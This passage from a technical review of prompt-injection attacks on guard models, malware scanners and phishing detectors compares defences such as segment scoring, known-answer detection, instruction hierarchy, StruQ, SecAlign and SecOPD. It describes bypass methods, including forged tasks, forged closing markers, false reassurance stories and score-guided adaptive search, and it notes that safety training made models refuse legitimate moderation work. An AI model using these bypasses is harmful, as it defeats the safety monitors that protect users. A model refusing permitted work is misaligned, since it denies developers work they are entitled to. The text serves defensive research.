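One harmful request scored 0.999 by itself and 0.023 with a forged task added. Segment scoring would separate the request from the harmless decoy and return at least 0.999. The formula also includes the whole content, so it can still detect harm that is visible only when the segments appear together.

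Kanwat tested both defences on two groups of forged tasks. The second group used different label formats, languages and decoys. The harmless structured text consisted of 500 items such as forms, chat logs and lists of questions and answers.

| Defence | Bypass rate, first group | Bypass rate, unfamiliar group | Harmless structured text flagged | Harmless text with a forged task flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
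| None | 87.9% | 75.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Label filter | 0% | 23.2% | 58.6% | 87.5% |
| Segment scoring | 0% | 23.4% | 9.8% | 13.0% |

The filter alone flagged 54.8% of the harmless structured text, and the guard's own false alarms raised this to 58.6%. Such a filter would be useless for a service that screens forms or chat logs. The filter added no false alarms on Kanwat's general sample of harmless text, where the rate stayed at 5.9%. Segment scoring is much more precise, but it requires an extra run of the guard for every segment.

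Nearly all the remaining bypasses used labels in other languages. One type of attack with Spanish labels got past the filter 97.2% of the time, and one with Chinese labels 88.4%. A longer list would catch both, so the 23% mainly reflects how well Kanwat's list covered the attacks.

A longer list of labels wouldn't stop attacks that contain none, because a program that cuts only at labels would leave their content in one piece. In another experiment, Kanwat searched for harmless prompts to place around each harmful request, using the guard's score to choose among up to 300 attempts. This got 35 of 50 requests past the unprotected guard without any labels or forged question.

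Dropping a random segment takes less computation than scoring every segment, but it rarely removes the injected one. *ObliInjection* (2025) tested attacks on models that combine text from several sources and found that its attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time on Amazon reviews when the software dropped one review at random.

### Using a model to detect injections

A filter can also use a language model to check content for injected instructions. In *known-answer detection*, the software generates a random string of letters and tells a detection model to repeat it while ignoring the untrusted content that follows. The filter treats the content as clean if the model returns the string, and otherwise assumes that the model followed an injected instruction.

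This defence relies on the same weakness it is meant to detect. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, point out that the random string sits in the same prompt as the injected text, so an attacker who knows about the check doesn't need to know the string. The injected text can tell the model to return the string during the check but behave differently during its real task. The detection model follows that instruction, and the content passes.

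The miss rate against such an attacker has two parts:

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂

ε₁ is the probability that the model follows the check despite the injection, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the injected text. The check misses an ordinary attack only in the first case, because a model that follows the injected text does not return the string.

In an example with invented numbers, a detection model follows the check 30% of the time and the injected text 60% of the time. It misses 30% of ordinary attacks and 90% of adaptive ones. Its developer then trains it to follow injected text more readily, so it follows the check 2% of the time and the injected text 97% of the time. It now misses 2% of ordinary attacks and 99% of adaptive ones.

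DataSentinel is a defence that uses a trained detection model. Its developers had reported near-perfect accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues tested it against an adaptive attack with seven kinds of injected task, using 600 samples of each. It detected 1.3% to 12.7% of the attacks for six of the tasks, and 53.5% for summarisation, which its developers had used in training. Compared with the untrained model, DataSentinel was only about 1% better against existing attacks and up to 88% worse against the adaptive attack.

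The paper's result applies only to detectors that have to obey injected text to notice it, which is narrower than the title suggests. A model asked directly whether a passage contains an injection doesn't have this flaw, although it still reads the attacker's text and could be misled by it. Known-answer detection is also poorly suited to detecting false reassurance, because a false story about malware contains no instruction that would distract the model from repeating the string.

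Other filters measure *perplexity*, roughly how unlikely a text is according to a language model, to catch the strange strings that automated attacks often produce. According to the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues, known-answer detection and two perplexity filters missed 40–100% of injections by JudgeDeceiver, an automated attack on model judges. Fluent injections written by a person should be even harder for a perplexity filter to catch.

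### Boundaries and warnings in the prompt

Developers can mark where the untrusted content begins and ends, and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside. This adds only a few tokens, but it didn't stop forged tasks in Kanwat's tests. Adding a warning to the policy left the bypass rate unchanged, and enclosing the content in random, single-use markers left it at 93%. If the guard judges the last complete task it finds, a forged task can work without giving an order or imitating the outer markers.

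Yao and colleagues had better results with news articles. They compared a two-sentence warning with a fuller version that put markers around the article and gave explicit rules for treating it as data. They ran tests on 300 articles with the note that called a false topic certain, and the table shows how often the note changed the verdict to that topic.

| Model | No defence | Brief warning | Markers and rules |
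|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 100% | 99% | 33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Jev | 15% | 9% | 3% |

The brief warning had almost no effect on the three general-purpose models but protected Microsoft-Decision-1 completely. Neither version changed accuracy on unaltered articles by more than one percentage point. Yao and colleagues didn't test the markers and the rules separately, so either could be responsible for most of the effect.

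For gpt-6-luna, the rules came after the question, and an attacker who knew the markers could exploit this. A note that began with a forged closing marker changed 89% of the model's verdicts, but only 3–4% when the rules were in the system message.

The injected text probably explains part of the difference from Kanwat's results, because a rule against following instructions applies directly to a note that gives an instruction. The models may explain some of it too. Yao and colleagues also tried a forged closing marker followed by updated rules and a new article, which is close to a forged task. It changed at most 3 of 95 verdicts on Kimi-K3 and on Qwen3.8-Flash. Larger models may therefore follow boundaries that a small guard does not, but nobody has tested this with harmful content and the same forged tasks.

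In *ObliInjection*, attacks still succeeded 96.3% of the time when each review was labelled separately to mark its boundaries. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested two warnings against adaptive comments in code. The first told detectors to treat every comment as untrusted and base the verdict on the code alone. The second also required them to reach a verdict from the code before considering the comments. Both gave little protection, and attacks sometimes succeeded more often than without a warning.

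### Asking the model to verify claims

A warning about instructions doesn't address false reassurance, so Choi and colleagues wrote a prompt telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that a file's claims about itself needed verification. The prompt also explained that the malware's author controlled the text, section names and descriptive data in each file. It didn't mention cover stories, so it wasn't tailored to their own attack.

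| Verdict on 35 malicious files with the false story | Ordinary prompt | Verification prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 29 | 15 |
| Suspicious or unknown | 2 | 7 |
| Malicious | 4 | 13 |

The prompt roughly halved the share of files that Gemini rated benign, but that share was still 42.9%. If the software blocked only files rated malicious, 22 of the 35 files would get through. The test included no harmless files, so it doesn't show whether the more sceptical prompt would also make Gemini reject legitimate security software.

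A model prompted to verify a claim may have nothing to check it against. Choi and colleagues therefore propose that ordinary code check a file's digital signature and compare the claimed vendor with the name on its certificate. The model would then receive each claim labelled as verified, unverified or contradicted. They haven't tested this, but it addresses the cause of the error more directly than a prompt does, because writing a company's name in a file doesn't produce that company's valid signature.

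### InjectDefuser

Koide and colleagues built a defence called InjectDefuser that uses outside evidence in this way to detect phishing pages. Suppose a page at a random address imitates Microsoft's login page and contains hidden text claiming to be a university training exercise. InjectDefuser handles it in four steps:

1. It encloses the page's code in markers with an unpredictable identifier. The prompt tells the model to treat everything inside as untrusted, and to ignore role changes, requests for another format and claims that the page is for research or training.
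2. It splits the web address into parts, so that the model can see the real domain separately from reassuring words elsewhere in the address.
3. A small language model identifies the brand from the page's title and description. The software looks up Microsoft's genuine domains and adds them to the prompt.
4. After the main model answers, the software checks that the answer has the right fields and types of value. It corrects small errors and flags serious ones as a possible injection.

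For each model, the table compares InjectDefuser with the better of the two ordinary prompts. It shows the share of attacks that succeeded, counting both wrong and missing verdicts as successes.

| Model | Text in page, ordinary prompt | Text in page, InjectDefuser | Text in address, ordinary prompt | Text in address, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
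| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 61.7% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.4% | 36.7% | 0% | 0% |

The same defence can work well with one model and poorly with another. InjectDefuser nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5, but Llama 4 still failed on most pages. With Grok 4 Fast, InjectDefuser did worse than the detailed prompt when the injected text was in the address.

Koide and colleagues report no separate results for the marked boundaries, the list of domains or the output check. They argue that testing the components separately would produce unrealistic configurations. But a developer who has no list of genuine domains would have to use the other components without it, and can't tell from these results how well they would work.

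The models' explanations give some indirect evidence about the warnings. With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 mentioned an injection in 871 of its 2,000 answers, Grok 4 Fast in 734, Gemma 3 in 99 and Llama 4 in 3. The warnings probably help most when a model detects the injection. Gemma 3's rate of resisting attacks still rose by about 19 percentage points, so it may have benefited from the list of domains, or from the warnings without mentioning them.

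That list covered the brands that the test pages imitated, which made the test easier for the defence. A real service would need a much larger list and would have to keep it current. The brand lookup also starts from the page's title and description, which the attacker writes. If the small model picks the wrong brand, the main model gets the wrong domains.

The list can also help prevent false alarms. A model given strong warnings about injections may mistake ordinary text on a genuine site for an attack, and a matching domain is a reason to classify the site as legitimate.

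With GPT-5, processing a site took 14.65 seconds on average, including 3.08 seconds for InjectDefuser's own steps. The longer prompt added at least 573 tokens per page, which cost about $0.0007, or roughly $70 for 100,000 pages, excluding the cost of maintaining the list.

### Checking the answer

All five of GPT-5's remaining failures on the altered pages were malformed answers. Koide and colleagues counted them as successful attacks, even though InjectDefuser's output check is designed to flag such answers. If the software had held those five pages for review, none of the 2,000 would have got through. Holding pages with malformed answers is a simple addition to other defences, but it doesn't help when the model wrongly returns a well-formed "safe".

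Koide and colleagues leave open whether software should treat every failed answer as a sign that a site is malicious, since an unrelated fault in the service would then make the software block harmless sites.

Holding low-confidence verdicts is less reliable. The alarm that Yao and colleagues tested missed many of the verdicts changed by a plain note. When the note also included the sentence calling the false topic certain, the alarm missed 95–100% of the changed verdicts on the three general-purpose models. The attacker didn't need to query the model or know the alarm's threshold.

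Results on guard models seem similar. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Azizi and colleagues in which the software sent the least certain 10% of traffic for review. With this review, an average of 54% of attacked items wrongly passed, down from 60%.

### Second opinions and conventional scanners

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. When the certain note fooled one of the three general-purpose models, each of the others chose the same false topic on 99–100% of those articles. The original model also repeated the false topic every time it was asked again with a reworded question and reordered answers.

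Jev, which resists such notes better, gave the same false topic for only 10–12% of those articles. Yao and colleagues combined Jev with the confidence alarm, raising an alarm if Jev disagreed with the first model or the first model was unsure. Only 22 of the 192 verdicts that the note had changed went undetected with Kimi-K3, and 23 of 193 with Qwen3.8-Flash. But Jev and gpt-6-luna disagreed on 6% of unaltered articles, so that pair couldn't meet the 5% limit on false alarms. An attacker could also adapt to Jev, since text found by an automated search changed its verdict on 78% of articles.

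Conventional scanners don't interpret the story in a file, so they differ more from language models than language models differ from each other. However, the way an attacker adds the story can still affect their results. Windows Defender detected 39 of the 50 malicious Windows files that Choi and colleagues collected, but missed 10 of those 39 after the researchers added the false story. The added data and altered file details probably disturbed the patterns that Defender looks for.

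Defender still caught 29 of the 50 altered files, so blocking every file that either Defender or Gemini flagged would have stopped at least those 29. Defender would not have helped with Linux malware, because it detected none of the 40 Linux files even before the files were altered.

Blocking whatever any layer flags also combines the layers' false alarms. Two independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless items would together flag 9.75%, since 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. For a company that receives 100,000 harmless emails a week, the second check would add 4,750 emails to review.

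## Training classifiers to resist, and why the problem persists

Filters and prompt warnings leave the model unchanged, but a developer who can retrain it can also try to change how it responds to injected text. Most research on this has focused on training general-purpose models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. This training has greatly reduced obedience to override commands. It has been less effective against false reassurance, and attackers who adapt to a trained model still get past most of these defences.

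### Ranking instructions by source

When two instructions conflict, a model can learn to follow the one from the more trusted source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed ranking the developer's system message first, the user's message second, and text from web pages and tools last. Lower-ranked instructions can still be legitimate, as when a user asks a shopping assistant to reply in Spanish. But for a narrow task such as summarising a text, the paper argues that no instruction inside the text is legitimate. Classifying a text is a narrow task of the same kind.

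For such tasks, the researchers had a model write injections. To collect correct answers, they explicitly warned a model to treat any instructions as data, and discarded the cases in which the injection worked anyway. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the remaining answers without the warning.

In one training example, the model has to list the main verbs in a passage that orders it to print a greeting. The correct answer includes the verbs in the order. An email classifier should likewise treat an injected order as part of the email it is judging. For web browsing, however, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to answer as if the injected text weren't there. An email classifier that did this would lose the evidence that the order provides.

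Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking more formally. If Cᵢ is the set of answers that the instructions at level i allow, and Bᵢ is the set still allowed after level i, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model considers instructions from most to least trusted and ignores any that would leave no permitted answer. Suppose a mail filter has recognised an email as phishing, and the email contains an injected order to label it "safe". The developer's rules allow only "unsafe", so the filter ignores the order. If the filter is unsure about the email, both labels may seem to satisfy the developer's rules, and the order no longer conflicts with them. Taken literally, the formula therefore protects a classifier least on content that is hard to judge. Wallace and colleagues avoid this problem with a stricter rule, under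 which the classifier ignores every instruction in the text.

Guo and colleagues retrained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks, such as never revealing a PIN or extracting a city name from a message in a fixed format. During training, an attacking model wrote a message that conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, tried it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised it. A short program checked whether the answer still followed the higher-ranked instruction. GPT-5 Mini's average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal test of injected instructions in agents, its score rose from 44% to 100%.

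Other researchers have changed the training examples or how training penalises errors. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and penalises violations according to their severity. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and uses programs to compute the answer to each, so a model can learn to prefer the right answer.

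### Separating instructions from data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler scheme with only two levels, instructions and data. Software puts the developer's prompt and the outside text in separate fields, marked with reserved tokens, and removes anything in the outside text that could imitate those markers. Chen, Piet and colleagues then trained models on examples with extra instructions in the data field, where the correct answer ignores them. Their main example is a classifier that detects whether an email is trying to sell something, tested on an email that contains an instruction to answer "no".

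Handwritten attacks on the trained models succeeded less than 2% of the time. But an automated search for effective strings of tokens succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97% without the defence.

Chen and colleagues regard the instruction hierarchy as a generalisation of StruQ, and note that OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini. In the security-log tests described above, that model resisted plain orders but often obeyed orders that seemed to come from someone in charge. Instruction-hierarchy training may have made the model better at resisting explicit commands than claims of authority, although its other safety training may also have contributed.

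StruQ rewards the right answer but doesn't directly penalise the attacker's. With x as the attacked input and y as the right answer, it minimises

loss = −log p(y | x)

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) showed the model both a right and a wrong answer and trained it to prefer the right one. This kept the success rate of most automated attacks below 10%. The improvement may be smaller for a classifier because, as Chen and colleagues point out, encouraging the right answer is almost the same as discouraging the wrong one when there are few possible answers. If "safe" and "unsafe" share nearly all the probability, raising "unsafe" from 0.2 to 0.9 must lower "safe" from 0.8 to about 0.1.

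SecAlign led to Meta-SecAlign, a version for larger models. Two of its developers, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, later helped show how weak it could be. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, compared it with a new method that gives feedback on every token. After the model answers an attacked input, the training compares two probabilities for each token zₜ:

feedback = log p(zₜ | clean input, original model) − log p(zₜ | attacked input, trained model)

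Both probabilities also depend on the tokens already written. Suppose the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.5, but the original model would give it only 0.001 without the injected text. The feedback is log(0.001/0.5), or about −6.2, which strongly discourages the token. Tokens in the legitimate answer get feedback near zero. This helps when a model answers the developer's question and then also follows the attacker's instructions.

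The table shows how often attacks succeeded against versions of Qwen3.6-27B. The trained attacker is a language model that Peng and colleagues trained separately against each version. It had ten attempts per text.

| Attack | No training | Meta-SecAlign | Reinforcement learning, one score per answer | SecOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 99.4% | 28.9% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
| Simple adaptive attack | 99.0% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
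| Trained attacker | 97.9% | 94.0% | 61.2% | 9.0% |
| Fixed attack on agents | 26.7% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 4.7% |

SecOPD's 9.0% is a large improvement with almost no loss of general ability, but it may not carry over to a filter. Most of these tests measure whether the model carries out an extra instruction, such as adding a sentence about winter. If a classifier answers with a single token, feedback on each token is the same as feedback on the whole answer, so SecOPD's main advantage disappears unless the model reasons first. SecOPD also trains the model to respond as if the injection were absent. Peng and colleagues warn that the model's reasoning then doesn't mention the injection, which could hinder software that checks the reasoning for attacks.

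### Training a guard on attacked examples

Kanwat applied these ideas to a guard, which has to judge the attacker's text rather than ignore it. The training starts with two copies of Shieldstral. One stays fixed and supplies target scores, while the other learns to match them. For content c made up of segments s, the target is

target(c) = max( f₀(c), max over s of f₀(s) )

where f₀ is the score from the fixed copy. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.97 by itself, a harmless addition scores 0.01, and the two together score 0.02 because the addition contains a forged task that diverts the guard. The target is the highest of the three, 0.97.

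The learning copy reads the combined text and adjusts its score p towards the target t by minimising

loss = −[ t ln p + (1 − t) ln(1 − p) ]

At the original score of 0.02, the loss is about 3.80. At 0.97 it is about 0.13, the lowest possible value for this target. The target is the same maximum that segment scoring computes for every message, but the trained guard doesn't need software to find the segments.

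The target also covers the reverse case. If harmless text scores 0.01 and a harmful addition scores 0.97, the target is again 0.97. A guard trained to ignore the addition would have a target of 0.01, so an attacker could put the harmful request in the addition. Kanwat trained such a guard for comparison.

| Shieldstral version | Bypass rate, unfamiliar forged tasks | Harmless text with a harmful addition flagged | Harmless text with a harmless forged task flagged |
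|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Trained on the highest score | 0.8–1.6% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Trained to ignore the addition | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

Both trained versions resist forged tasks, but the one that ignores additions misses nearly all the harm in those additions. Kanwat found almost the same gap after training a guard on simple "harmful" and "harmless" labels. That guard flagged only 8.0–8.6% of these items. Any classifier that learns to disregard suspicious additions could develop this weakness.

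The training used 5,000 items, each in one clean and two altered versions, plus 1,250 harmless forms, chat logs and similar texts. It took about 17 minutes on one graphics card. The unfamiliar attacks used label formats, harmless passages and questions that were not in the training data, but the added text always came after the request.

Despite its low bypass rate, Shieldstral still missed more than half of the harmful items in a sample without attacks. It caught 47.1% before training and 46.4–46.7% afterwards. The lack of improvement is by design, because the training targets come from the original guard, and any harm that guard fails to recognise gets a low target.

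The method also had side effects on other guards. On Llama Guard 3, it cut the bypass rate for unfamiliar attacks from 82.0% to 2.5%, but raised false alarms on harmless text with a harmless forged task from 2.4% to 22.5%. On Qwen3Guard, these false alarms rose from 10.5% to 25.9%. Neither guard raised more false alarms on ordinary text, so the practical effect depends on how often honest users send text that resembles a classifier's prompt. If 100 of a company's 100,000 weekly emails resembled one, Llama Guard 3 would wrongly flag about 22 of them instead of 2. A service for developers who share prompts could have far more of these false alarms.

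### When the attacker adapts

Kanwat then tested the trained guard against an attacker who could see its score. A program tried different additions to each harmful request, kept those that lowered the score and varied them further, using up to 300 queries per request. It got 47 of the 50 requests past the guard. A fixed list of 684 variants had got only 4 of the same requests through.

In 34 of the 47 successes, the added text was in a position that rarely appeared in the training data. Broader training might fix this but probably wouldn't fix everything. On 26 of the 47 requests, the program could also succeed with harmless text that contained no forged task. Such text had got 35 of 50 requests past the original guard, so training had reduced this weakness without removing it. A separate attack that used the guard's internal calculations succeeded on all 20 requests that Kanwat tried.

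Also using reserved tokens to mark where the content really begins and ends lowered the program's successes from 47 to 34. Kanwat trained only one guard with these tokens, and they made almost no difference against the fixed attacks.

The same pattern appears across many defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated attacks that all repeated the same cycle of proposing text, scoring the result and revising. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

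| Defence | Kind | Success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Prompt wording | over 95% |

Meta-SecAlign had reported a success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks from the same benchmark. The trained attacker of Peng and colleagues had a similar result, 94.0%, on a different model and benchmark. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 human entrants in a competition together succeeded in all of them.

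Fixed tests fail to predict these results because a defence can learn the attacks in the test, or attacks much like them. Nasr and colleagues compare this to earlier research on image classifiers, where training against prepared attacks also failed and only training that generated new attacks against the current model produced real robustness. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini in this way, then had 127 paid workers attack the original and retrained models, with cash bounties for success. The workers defeated the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%. When a second model also checked the answers, the rate fell to 7.1%.

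SecOPD doesn't fully fit that explanation. Peng and colleagues trained it mostly on simple injections that did not adapt to the model, yet the trained attacker succeeded against it only 9.0% of the time. The kind of feedback used in training may therefore matter as much as the attacks. But Peng and colleagues didn't test SecOPD against human attackers, and they expect that future attacks may defeat it.

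Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an attack would take. An attacker with so few limits, like one who adapts comments in code, is more realistic against a model that anyone can download than against a company's mail filter. A partial defence can still make attacks harder. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the share of individual attempts that succeeded fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

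### Obeying a policy while ignoring orders

A guard that accepts the developer's own policy has to follow rules written in ordinary language while ignoring injected orders written in the same language. Training could in principle make it too rigid to apply an unusual policy, or too likely to accept a fake one.

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models follow changing rules. In this benchmark, models judge 2,000 posts under four policies for different platforms. Each policy allows everything it doesn't forbid. For example, the policy for esports chat permits ordinary insults, while the one for shopping reviews forbids them.

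GPT-4.1's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 72% under the shopping policy and 51% under the esports policy. Dong and colleagues suggest that models react to offensive words instead of applying the rule. But precision also falls when fewer posts break the rules, even if the model is equally good at applying them. A model that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 20% of allowed posts would have a precision of 75% if 40% of posts were violations, and 53% if 20% were. The kinds of content that the shopping policy forbids are much more common in these posts than the kinds the esports policy forbids, which could explain most of the gap.

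Better evidence comes from the models that Dong and colleagues had to exclude. Even without an attack, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no usable answer for about 94% of posts under three of the four policies. Its safety training apparently prevented it from judging offensive text under the developer's rules.

The benchmark also tested the opposite risk on one model, DeepSeek-v3.1, by adding a false notice to each post that the moderation rules no longer applied. The model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. If the model had usually obeyed the notice, it would have flagged almost nothing and the score would have been close to zero.

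Dong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is applying the rules, not resisting false ones. That seems right for this notice, but although F1 changed little, precision rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.45, so the detection rate must have fallen more than F1 did. I estimate from the published averages that it fell by roughly 10 percentage points. DeepSeek-v3.1 was also one of three models that produced the benchmark's labels, which may have inflated its scores.

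A guard can therefore follow a written policy while ignoring injected orders, at least when the orders are openly worded. But this doesn't protect it from a forged task, which can leave the policy unchanged.

### When the claim may be true

Training can't simply teach a classifier to reject every claim in the content, since some are true. One of the worked examples Dong and colleagues gave to models is a post that quotes an abusive phrase to train moderators, and its correct label is "safe". But one of their attacks makes a similar claim, presenting an abusive post as part of a film script for educational use. When DeepSeek-v3.1 was asked to list every violation in a post, this claim reduced the share it found from 86% to 80%.

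Suppose 1,000 posts contain the same abusive phrase and the same claim that the phrase is included to train moderators. The claim is true in 900 of them. A classifier that treats the claim as true misses 100 abusive posts, and one that ignores it wrongly flags 900 harmless ones. If the posts are otherwise identical, no amount of training on their text can prevent both errors. The classifier would need outside evidence, such as whether the account belongs to a moderator.

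Most of the failures described so far aren't caused by this limit. For example, the false story about malware that misled Gemini 2.5 Pro never led Claude Opus 4.7 to rate a file benign. Better training could probably teach other models to compare a claim with the rest of the file. The limit matters more for hate speech and phishing, where the same words can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends them.

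### Stricter training and false alarms

Training a model to resist attacks can also make it reject legitimate text. Guo and colleagues measured this by leaving out the training tasks that penalised needless refusals. Without them, the average robustness score rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A classifier with the same problem would raise more false alarms or fail to give a verdict more often.

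Wallace and colleagues had seen a milder form of this in 2024, when their trained model became worse at handling harmless messages that resembled jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues found a related problem in detectors. Many successful injections read like ordinary notes about company procedure, and the detectors couldn't have flagged them without also flagging many more harmless texts.

The size of this trade-off varies. Guo and colleagues made GPT-5 Mini more robust by training it on the full set of tasks, and its score on an outside test of needless refusals barely changed, from 91% to 90%. Kanwat's training had a similarly small effect on Shieldstral's false alarms. In both cases, the training data included harmless examples that looked like attacks. Such examples can teach a model to tell harmless text from attacks only when the text itself contains a difference. Kanwat still doesn't know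 why the same training method caused so many more false alarms on Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard.
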